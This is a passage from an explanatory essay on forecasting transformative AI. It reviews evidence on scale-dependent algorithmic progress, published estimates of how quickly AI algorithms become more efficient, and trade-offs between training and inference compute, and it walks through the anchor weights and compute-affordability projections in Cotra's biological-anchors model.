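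The other change whose value depends on scale is the revised law for data. Developers who followed the earlier advice put most of their extra compute into larger models and too little into data, and this mistake becomes more expensive as budgets grow. For a budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, they estimate:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer trained on the old advice | 352 |
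| Revised balance between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two sources account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. With only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain might be a factor of 20.

The difference in slopes is better established than these totals. The experiments used around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP at most, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves the total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Nobody had closely studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. It is also unclear which balance of parameters and data many developers used before the revision.

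The conclusion may still understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, which both grew with compute. Using the first version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought also compares developers who kept increasing their training compute until 2025 with those who stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient for the first group and 155 times more efficient for the second.

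A steady rate of algorithmic progress can therefore appear even when nobody is inventing new algorithms. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with ever more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Extrapolating the 63% rate assumes that compute will keep growing, because the efficiency gains stop if it doesn't.

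For forecasts that assume continued growth in compute, the error can go the other way. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report argues that multiplying hardware by software underestimates future gains. The reviewer uses a study of speech models in which Transformers overtook LSTMs at 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, after which their advantage grew as *C*<sup>0.18</sup>. Someone who measured that advantage at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and applied it to a training run of 10<sup>36</sup> would miss a factor of

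(10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.18</sup> ≈ 150.

Three such breakthroughs would increase the error to a factor of several million. This assumes that future breakthroughs will also steepen the curve and that the curves will keep their slopes for another twelve orders of magnitude. There is good evidence that *k* changes, but nobody has measured the change anywhere near the scales in these forecasts. *GATE* leaves the effect out of its model and lists this as a limitation.

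### Gains that differ between tasks

Most measurements of *k* use the loss on text prediction, because loss changes smoothly and is easy to measure. But a forecaster wants to know how much compute a method saves on useful work, which can differ from how much it saves on text prediction. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making text prediction any more efficient. Davidson's reviewer similarly regarded chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a qualitative advance that the usual efficiency measures would miss.

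One remedy is to measure ability across many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model *m* a single ability *a*<sub>*m*</sub> and each test *b* a difficulty *d*<sub>*b*</sub>, and assumed that

score = *σ*(*s*<sub>*b*</sub>(*a*<sub>*m*</sub> − *d*<sub>*b*</sub>)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *s*<sub>*b*</sub> sets how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

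This works well enough for a single *k* to have some meaning. On tests with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. The exceptions suggest that developers specialise. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that required understanding images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. If Anthropic improves a method mainly for programming, the method's *k* will be larger for programming than for images, so no single figure will be right for both. An average *k* is therefore more useful for forecasting a broad range of abilities than for forecasting the hardest remaining task, which recent methods may have hardly helped with.

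### Ideas that compute cannot replace

Effective compute has a clear meaning only if the old method could have reached the new performance with enough compute. Suppose the old method stops improving at a loss of 3, however large the model is, and a new one reaches 2.5. No amount of extra compute would let the old method catch up, so *k* has no finite value. In effect, Yudkowsky suspected that scaled-up language models would level off like this before reaching human level.

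In the experiments with LSTMs, LSTMs and Transformers seemed to approach the same unavoidable loss. This suggests that an LSTM with enough extra compute could match a Transformer, though the extra compute needed rises steeply with the performance required. But the experiments covered only small models, so a plateau at a much larger scale wouldn't have shown up.

A shortage of data also creates a plateau. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues quote for the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, can never have a loss below

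1.69 + 410.7 / (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> ≈ 1.94,

even with infinitely many parameters. Once a model gets close to that limit, developers need either more text or a method that learns more from the same text, and they can't buy their way out with more chips.

Reinforcement learning can have a minimum scale too, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Forethought reports that the performance of small language models trained this way levels off well below that of larger ones, but knows of no measurement that expresses the method's benefit as a multiple of compute. The method helps little or not at all below the minimum scale, but may help a great deal above it.

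These cases matter because Davidson's requirement *R* is the compute that would have been enough to produce AGI with 2020's algorithms. If no amount of compute would have been enough, *R* is infinite, and progress in *A* can't be measured relative to it. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing a later reference year whose algorithms would be enough, but then needs a reason to think such algorithms exist.

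### The compute needed to find better algorithms

The forecasting formula adds the growth rates of compute and algorithms as if they were independent. But as Moravec argued, researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the compute available for experiments is the bottleneck. If *X* is that compute, their model is

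d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup> *X*<sup>*λ*</sup>.

The constant *λ* describes how much additional experiments speed up progress, and *β* describes how much harder each further improvement is to find. Dividing by *A* shows that its growth rate is proportional to *X*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>. If *X* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually settles at a growth rate that keeps this ratio constant, which means that

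growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *X*.

In this model, slower growth in compute delays the target both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. In the example from the start, the gap is six orders of magnitude, and each year physical compute closes half an order and algorithms a quarter, so the target is eight years away. If experimental and training compute grow together, these rates make *λ*/*β* 0.5. If the growth of compute halves and algorithms keep their pace, the wait becomes 6 / 0.5 = 12 years. If algorithmic progress also halves, it becomes 6 / 0.375 = 16 years.

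Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to METR's task time horizon, which they treat as a function of *A* × *C*. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests.

They tested only part of the model. Within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate, as they had predicted. This test does not show whether experiments or researchers limit the discovery of algorithms. They call their assumption contestable and say they chose it partly because it keeps the mathematics simple.

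The rival view is that more or better researchers can make up for scarce compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* imagines AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It holds compute fixed and models software progress as depending on both experiments and thinking. Under this view, algorithmic growth could speed up dramatically, whereas under the first view fixed compute would make it fade towards zero.

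An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues contains a formula that covers both views. It replaces *X* with

*X*<sup>1 − *s*</sup> × *W*<sup>*s*</sup>,

where *W* is research labour and *s* is its importance relative to compute. In Forethought's scenario, *W* grows 900-fold and *X* stays the same. If *s* is 0.5, the combined input to research rises 30-fold. If *s* is 0.1, it only doubles. The record so far can't tell us *s*, because the number of researchers and their compute have both been growing. If they grow at similar rates, the formula gives the same result as the simpler model.

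The compute an experiment needs is therefore central to the dispute. Davidson's reviewer thought researchers could use several orders of magnitude less compute than a leading training run to estimate how a new design will scale, and that this amount might not rise over time. Gundlach and colleagues' own study supports this up to a point, because the Transformer's steeper slope was already visible using eight V100 chips for three days.

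However, they knew from years of experience which design to test and how to tune it. A researcher choosing among hundreds of unproven ideas could easily discard one that looks modest on a small model. Small tests can also make the wrong idea look better. Forethought cites work in which removing low-quality text from the training data helped when compute was scarce but did harm when it was plentiful. If the most valuable algorithms are those that need scale, as the evidence on Transformers suggests, experiments will probably have to grow with the training runs they are meant to improve. Small experiments may be enough for refinements whose gain is the same at every scale, but most of the measured progress has come from other changes.

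Forethought points out that this doesn't settle how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's. Past progress at a fixed scale was slower than the usual figures suggest, which is a reason to expect slower progress in that case too. But each new scale may also make possible useful algorithms that nobody could have noticed before, and researchers might take a long time to exhaust them.

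### Exchanging training compute for running compute

Developers can also get the same performance from a less heavily trained model by using more compute each time it runs. *GATE* writes the exchange as

*C*<sub>total</sub> = *C*<sub>training</sub> × *ι*<sup>1/*m*</sup>,

where *ι* is the factor by which running compute increases and *m* is between 1 and 2. The formula gives another set of equal-performance lines, with training compute on one axis and running compute on the other, but these lines have ends.

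The estimate of *m* comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which compares several ways of exchanging training compute for inference compute. A developer can make up for less training by letting a model reason at length, or by taking many answers from it and picking the best. A developer can also train a small model for longer than usual so that it needs less compute to run.

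Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives the example of a developer that uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model and the same amount to run it. To double the output, the developer can run twice as many copies, or double the training compute so that the model needs less compute for each piece of work. Both options bring the total to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The exchange could matter a great deal to forecasts because anyone who can train a huge model can also run many copies of it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in three months. That requires chips running at about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, which could later run more than ten million copies of a model that uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. The developer could give each copy 1,000 times as much compute and still run over ten thousand of them. If this extra compute replaced even one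 order of magnitude of training compute, the forecast date would move 16 months earlier at the example's growth rate of 0.75 orders of magnitude a year.

Davidson considered this exchange but had switched it off in the version of his model that the reviewer tested. He thought experiments supported it for at least a few orders of magnitude, and that in theory it might continue indefinitely. In the reviewer's theoretical model, it stopped after about three orders of magnitude. The reviewer also thought Davidson should switch it on, because developers were very likely to make the exchange and it changed the results a lot.

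Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since made the exchange routine. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces charts showing how o1's performance on a mathematics competition changed with both the compute used for its final training and the compute used to answer.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates the exchange rate from results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, though the two numbers differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Either figure fits the range that Villalobos and Atkinson had found before reasoning models existed. MIRI also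 found that a weak model can't reach every score by reasoning for longer.

Whether the exchange saves money depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer can train either a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per answer, or one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> to train and 10<sup>16</sup> per answer. The second saves 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in training but uses an extra 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> per answer, so a billion answers use up the saving. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a model that works on a few thousand scientific problems never would. Extra running compute is therefore more likely to bring forward the date when AI first does a difficult task than the date when it does such tasks cheaply for everyone.

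Reasoning models also complicate the measurement of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but they cost much more to run. A forecaster who only multiplies *A* by ten ignores this added cost, which recurs with every answer. If the forecaster has also lowered *R* on the assumption that future models will reason for longer, the forecast counts the same gain twice.

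## How fast algorithms have improved, and how far they could go

Published estimates of the annual growth factor of *A*, the efficiency gained from better algorithms, range from about 1.1 to 60. All of them measure how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result has fallen, but they differ in which result they fix and which models they compare.

### Measurements up to 2024

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected performance records from fields such as chess, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. In most of them, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. If hardware doubles in power every two years, this means that algorithms improve performance by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. Few of these problems resemble training a large neural network, so the survey is mainly useful as evidence that gains from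 software can be about as large as gains from hardware.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, measured how much less training compute later networks needed to match the image-recognition accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. They found faster rates for some language and game-playing systems over shorter periods. But by 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was far behind the best, and a method that reduces the compute needed for an old result may not help as much with a new one.

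Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers instead of tracking a single performance target. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports their result as the compute needed halving every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8. The estimate covers only vision algorithms, which is a weakness for forecasting because algorithms for transformative AI may improve faster or slower. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* therefore starts from this rate but applies a separate multiplier.

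*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most writers round to 3. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain reported in this paper.

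The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the developers with the most chips also have the best methods, a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from chips to methods, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting error could go in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The 95% interval also widened with updated data, to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

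### Measurements since 2025

Ho and colleagues used their combined ability scale to estimate the rate again. They assumed that a model's ability is

*g* × ln *C* + *q*,

where *C* is its training compute, *g* is how much ability rises with compute, and *q* is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. To find *g*, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, since compute should explain the differences between them. They had enough data for only three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average *g* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

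e<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

a year. The weak point is *g*. If compute adds little ability, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. The first two Llama generations imply rates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, and Ho and colleagues could not find out why. They put the overall range at 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates progress without a statistical model of ability. Scher took models released from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten tests. At each of several score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold in an average that gives more weight to the levels he trusted more.

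As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40 times a year. But the slopes of his lines range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had worked on the ability scale with Ho, suspected that two unusually wasteful models were responsible. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the spread showed that the method was unreliable. Even so, their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one particular DeepSeek model, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

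Only part of algorithmic progress is common to all developers, because some know things that others don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the shared part from the rest. They used training compute, release period and developer to explain the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period and the last, whose midpoints are a little over a year and a half apart, which is about 3.5 times a year. On a mathematics test the factor was 11, or a little over 4 a year. The calculation treats each developer's advantage as constant, so the shared rate excludes improvements that a company made during those years and kept to itself.

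Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, pooled four earlier results and estimated that algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Two of the four are the halving times given above for image classifiers and language models. The third is the 3.2-fold yearly fall, after correction for cheaper hardware, in the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions mentioned earlier. The fourth and lowest, 1.1 times a year, comes from the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues and counts only the 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that did not depend on scale. The pooled figure mixes the compute needed to run models, which was Tadepalli's main interest, with the compute needed to train them, and much of its data predates 2024, so it is not evidence that progress has recently slowed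 to 2.5 times a year.

Ho's own best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, including gains from the training that follows pretraining. He gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times and warns that he might answer differently on another day.

| Source | What had to stay fixed | Period | Factor per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none |
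| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy of image classifiers | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Performance in pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 1.1 | none |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability across 38 tests | to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, median line | Score on an index of ten tests | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to 30,000 between lines |
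| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 2023–2025 | 57 | the same |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Score on MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | 3.5 | none |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Several | 2012–2025 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | Ability in general | recent years | 10 | 2 to 50 |

### Why the rates disagree

Reviews of the subject give different ranges depending on which of these figures they cite. Bengio and colleagues give a yearly improvement of 2 to 6 times, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3 to 60 times. Some of the disagreement is noise, but the highest figures also measure something different from the rest.

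Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. Progress at the frontier depends instead on how much compute older methods would have needed to match today's best model, and nobody has ever done such a training run. Catch-up should usually be faster because later developers know that the result is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's output.

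The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of his levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million, in a year.

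Data from Mertens and colleagues show how much the choice matters even with a single test. The compute needed for a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold after January 2023 among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Since the data end in March 2025, these are rates of at least 6 and 60 times a year, compared with 3.5 times a year for shared progress. The result depends on the smallest model that reaches the score, so including more small models, and more varied ones, makes progress look faster.

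A forecast of when the first human-level AI will arrive should use the frontier rate of algorithmic progress. If the target is six orders of magnitude away and physical compute stays constant, algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.7 per year would reach it in 14 years, and algorithms that improve by a factor of 60 per year would reach it in less than three and a half. The catch-up rate should be used to forecast how soon other developers could afford to repeat the achievement.

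Even at the frontier, the evidence seems to conflict. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise the ability of leading models by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the 0.55 they gained. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, and find that it can explain the entire improvement between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. But the compute of their best models grew about 5,000-fold in less than two years, whereas Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest models' compute grows about fivefold a year. When Meta released Llama 2, GPT-4 was already available and considerably better. Starting from Llama 2 therefore exaggerates both how much compute grew at the frontier and how much of the progress compute explains.

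Researchers also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. Most estimates attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. *A* therefore includes the effect of better training data, which may be a large part of it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, the second should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs are too similar to plausibly explain a gain that large on their own. Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho cites, attributes most of the gain to data that developers have cleaned, selected or generated for the tasks they care about.

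A forecaster can count better data as part of *A* if it will also help the first human-level model. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is less likely to help, because no developer can distil a human-level model before one exists. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models as far as they could identify them. Scher included them, which is reasonable because a developer who is catching up does have a teacher. In practice the choice may matter less than it should, because Ho and colleagues got similar results with distilled models included, and because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, which makes distilled models hard to identify.

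*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies the usual rate of 3 by another 3 to account for improvements in training after pretraining, which makes 9. The second 3 is an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Scher's higher rates include these improvements, but he scored reasoning models at their highest effort and did not count the extra compute they use to answer. Shah objected that this understates the compute these models need. He added that developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Both would make recent models look more efficient than they are.

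The best-supported rate for pretraining before 2024 is about 3, with a wide interval around it. Reasoning models and better data have probably raised the total rate at the frontier since then. Raising the estimate to 10 relies mostly on one well-informed person's judgement, and the figures of 16 and above apply to the question about catching up.

### A human lifetime as the target

A measured rate says nothing about how long the improvement can continue. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the brain comparison to estimate how much room is left. Suppose that the first AI with human ability takes 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train. A person acquires the same ability with Cotra's lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup>. The AI's training would then be

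10<sup>29</sup> / 10<sup>24</sup> = 100,000

times less efficient than a human lifetime. Since people exist, learning that efficiently must be possible, so algorithms could improve by at least another five orders of magnitude after AI had reached human level. At 2.7 times a year that would take about twelve years, and at 10 times a year it would take five.

Unlike a forecast based on the lifetime figure, this use of it doesn't assume that the first human-level AI will learn as efficiently as a child. The less efficient that AI is, the more room for improvement there will be. But the size of the gap depends directly on the assumed 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP were enough, the gap would be a factor of 1,000.

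It depends just as directly on the 10<sup>24</sup>, which increases with the estimate of the brain's speed. The table gives the result for Cotra's central figure, both ends of Carlsmith's main range and one extreme value.

| Brain FLOP/s | Computation in a lifetime | Factor by which the lifetime is more efficient | Years to close the gap at 2.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10 million | 16 |
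| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 100,000 | 12 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1,000 | 7 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | 0.1 | none |

In the last row the AI is already ten times as efficient as a person, so the comparison gives no reason to expect further progress. The argument holds for any estimate in Carlsmith's main range, but "at least five orders of magnitude" should be something like "probably three to seven".

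The lifetime figure also leaves out the evolution that gave a newborn's brain its structure, much as the figure for DistilBERT leaves out the training of BERT. If every training run had to rediscover that structure, the comparison would be very unfair to the AI.

Developers would only have to discover this inborn structure once, though, because they could easily copy a good learning rule or set of starting parameters into every later model. Inborn structure is therefore one of the improvements that might close the gap, not a reason to think the gap is smaller. The lifetime figure doesn't measure how much research or computation it would take to find that structure.

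Another problem is that "human ability" can mean two things. One lifetime produces a person who is expert in perhaps one or two fields, while AGI in Davidson's sense would do the cognitive work of nearly every profession. If the fair comparison is with 1,000 specialists, their lifetimes add up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the gap shrinks to a factor of 100. That overcorrects, because all 1,000 separately learned to see, walk and talk, and a single model would need to learn these skills only once. Still, a broadly trained model seems inefficient partly because it learns so many fields.

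### Whether human efficiency is a limit

The argument doesn't imply that human learning is the best possible. Evolution didn't select people for their ability to learn algebra. A child also can't choose the most instructive experiences from all of human history, or combine what a thousand copies of itself learned on the same day.

Developers could also stop well short of human efficiency. Tadepalli compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, and estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement would take between 15 and 16 doublings, or roughly 46,000 times as much research as developers have done so far. No human workforce could grow that much, so AI systems would have to do most of the research. The estimate is very uncertain, and across Tadepalli's 95% interval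 the research needed ranges from about 100 times to about 100 billion times what developers have done so far. The estimate is also based mainly on the efficiency of running models, and training efficiency may improve at a different rate.

Research needs computing power as well as researchers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team that found the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is more hopeful. It suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time, and that they might look for other kinds if the supply of chips were fixed.

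Matching a human lifetime means getting human ability from a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is smaller than today's leading runs. Algorithms that help only in very large runs would make little difference at that size, yet they account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If only gains that are the same at every scale continued, at 1.1 times a year, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take more than 130 years.

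## From a compute requirement to a date

Cotra's anchors give median requirements between about 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. To turn them into dates, she gives each anchor a weight, projects how much compute developers will be able to buy each year, and lowers the requirements as algorithms improve. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by year *t* is then

*P*(*t*) = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*),

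where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of anchor *i*, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is the chance, if that anchor is right, that developers can afford its requirement by then.

### Weighing the anchors

Cotra splits the hypothesis about a brain-sized network into three, one for each range of horizon length. She also includes a seventh possibility, that none of her six hypotheses would work.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Main reason |
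|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Existing models need far more examples than people do |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | Learning to predict what happens next may account for most of the training cost |
| Genome | 10% | A design that compact is hard to find, but the genome may indicate how many long examples a model needs |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | Developers can probably shorten a horizon of months to hours or days |
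| Network, long horizon | 15% | A cautious default that assumes no shortcuts |
| Evolution | 10% | Training might be much less efficient than the default assumes |
| None of these | 10% | Even evolution's computation might not be enough |

She started with the hypothesis that required the most computation, giving a 90% chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network's computation or less would be enough, which left 10% for the evolution hypothesis. She then divided the 80% among the five hypotheses that required less computation than evolution, mostly by judging how likely the various shortcuts were to work.

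The 80% is the most important of these judgements. Cotra thought it could be wrong if gradient descent got stuck in poor solutions at any scale, or if a transformative model had to be much larger than the brain or needed far more data than she assumed. She found no strong reason to expect either, but she could see how someone might say one third instead. If the probabilities of the five hypotheses that require less compute all shrank in proportion, this change alone would cut her probability for 2050 from 46% to about 20%.

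She also thought 25% would be defensible for "none of these", but not 50%. Under "none of these", she assumes that no transformative AI arrives this century, so her forecast for 2100 can't exceed 90%.

### Compute that companies could already afford

Before combining the distributions, Cotra adjusts them for the fact that nobody had built a transformative model by 2020. She assigns zero probability to requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and leaves probabilities above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP unchanged. In between, the share of the original probability she keeps rises evenly with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP keeps half. She then scales each distribution back up so that it totals 100%.

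This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of each of the others. She allows for the loss when she sets the weights, which is one reason the lifetime anchor gets only 5%. (She describes the evidence against it as almost a factor of two, though losing 30% is a factor of about 1.4.)

The adjustment rests on an argument about markets. AlphaStar's training cost around $1 million, and many companies could have spent hundreds of times more if they had expected a large profit. If that much spending were enough to train a transformative model, investors would be drastically undervaluing AI companies. World economic growth would also have to jump from about 3% a year to about 30% with no intermediate stage. Cotra would expect AI to have been earning much more by 2020 if such a model had been within reach, though she doesn't think markets are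 always efficient or technology always advances smoothly.

The argument works only if companies could have recognised the opportunity. It is fairly strong against the idea that a somewhat larger version of a 2020 model would have been transformative, since companies would have seen useful results as they scaled up. It is much weaker against the idea that modest compute would be enough once several years of research had found the right design, because a company without that design has no reason to buy the chips.

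### What developers could afford each year

Affordable compute depends on hardware prices and budgets. For prices, Cotra started with the V100 chip, which cost about $1 an hour to rent, and assumed that a training run would use a third of its rated speed. At the 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s given earlier for this chip, a dollar bought

10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 1/3 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

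She projected 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> for 2025, with the price halving every 2.5 years after that. Prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and survived several changes of technology. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, she also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about a factor of six. Roughly a factor of three would come from moving data less, and a factor of two from using less precise numbers. For the longer term, she was counting on a new technology, such as computing with light.

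She assumed that improvement would stop at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per dollar, which her trend reaches around 2078. She thought this projection was the part of her report most likely to contain mistakes that an expert could point out, since she had neither read the chip industry's own forecasts nor interviewed hardware specialists. It seemed solid to her only until about 2040.

For spending, Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025. She then estimated how much a company might pay for a whole project to build transformative AI, and what share would go to the final training run. These estimates implied that spending would double every two years until 2040 and grow more slowly after that. (*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses a single doubling time of 2.5 years, which Cotra accepted as a fair description.) She capped spending at 1% of the output of the largest national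 economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

The calculation below simplifies her model by letting each quantity grow steadily until it reaches its limit. It uses the 2.5-year doubling time and an American economy of $21 trillion in 2020. The last column gives the output of her full model.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
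|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $4 billion | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 8% |
| 2050 | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | $510 billion | 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 46% |
| 2100 | 10<sup>24</sup> | $2.2 trillion | 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 78% |

Spending reaches its ceiling in the 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy, so most further growth in affordable compute has to come from cheaper hardware.

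### How fast the requirements fall

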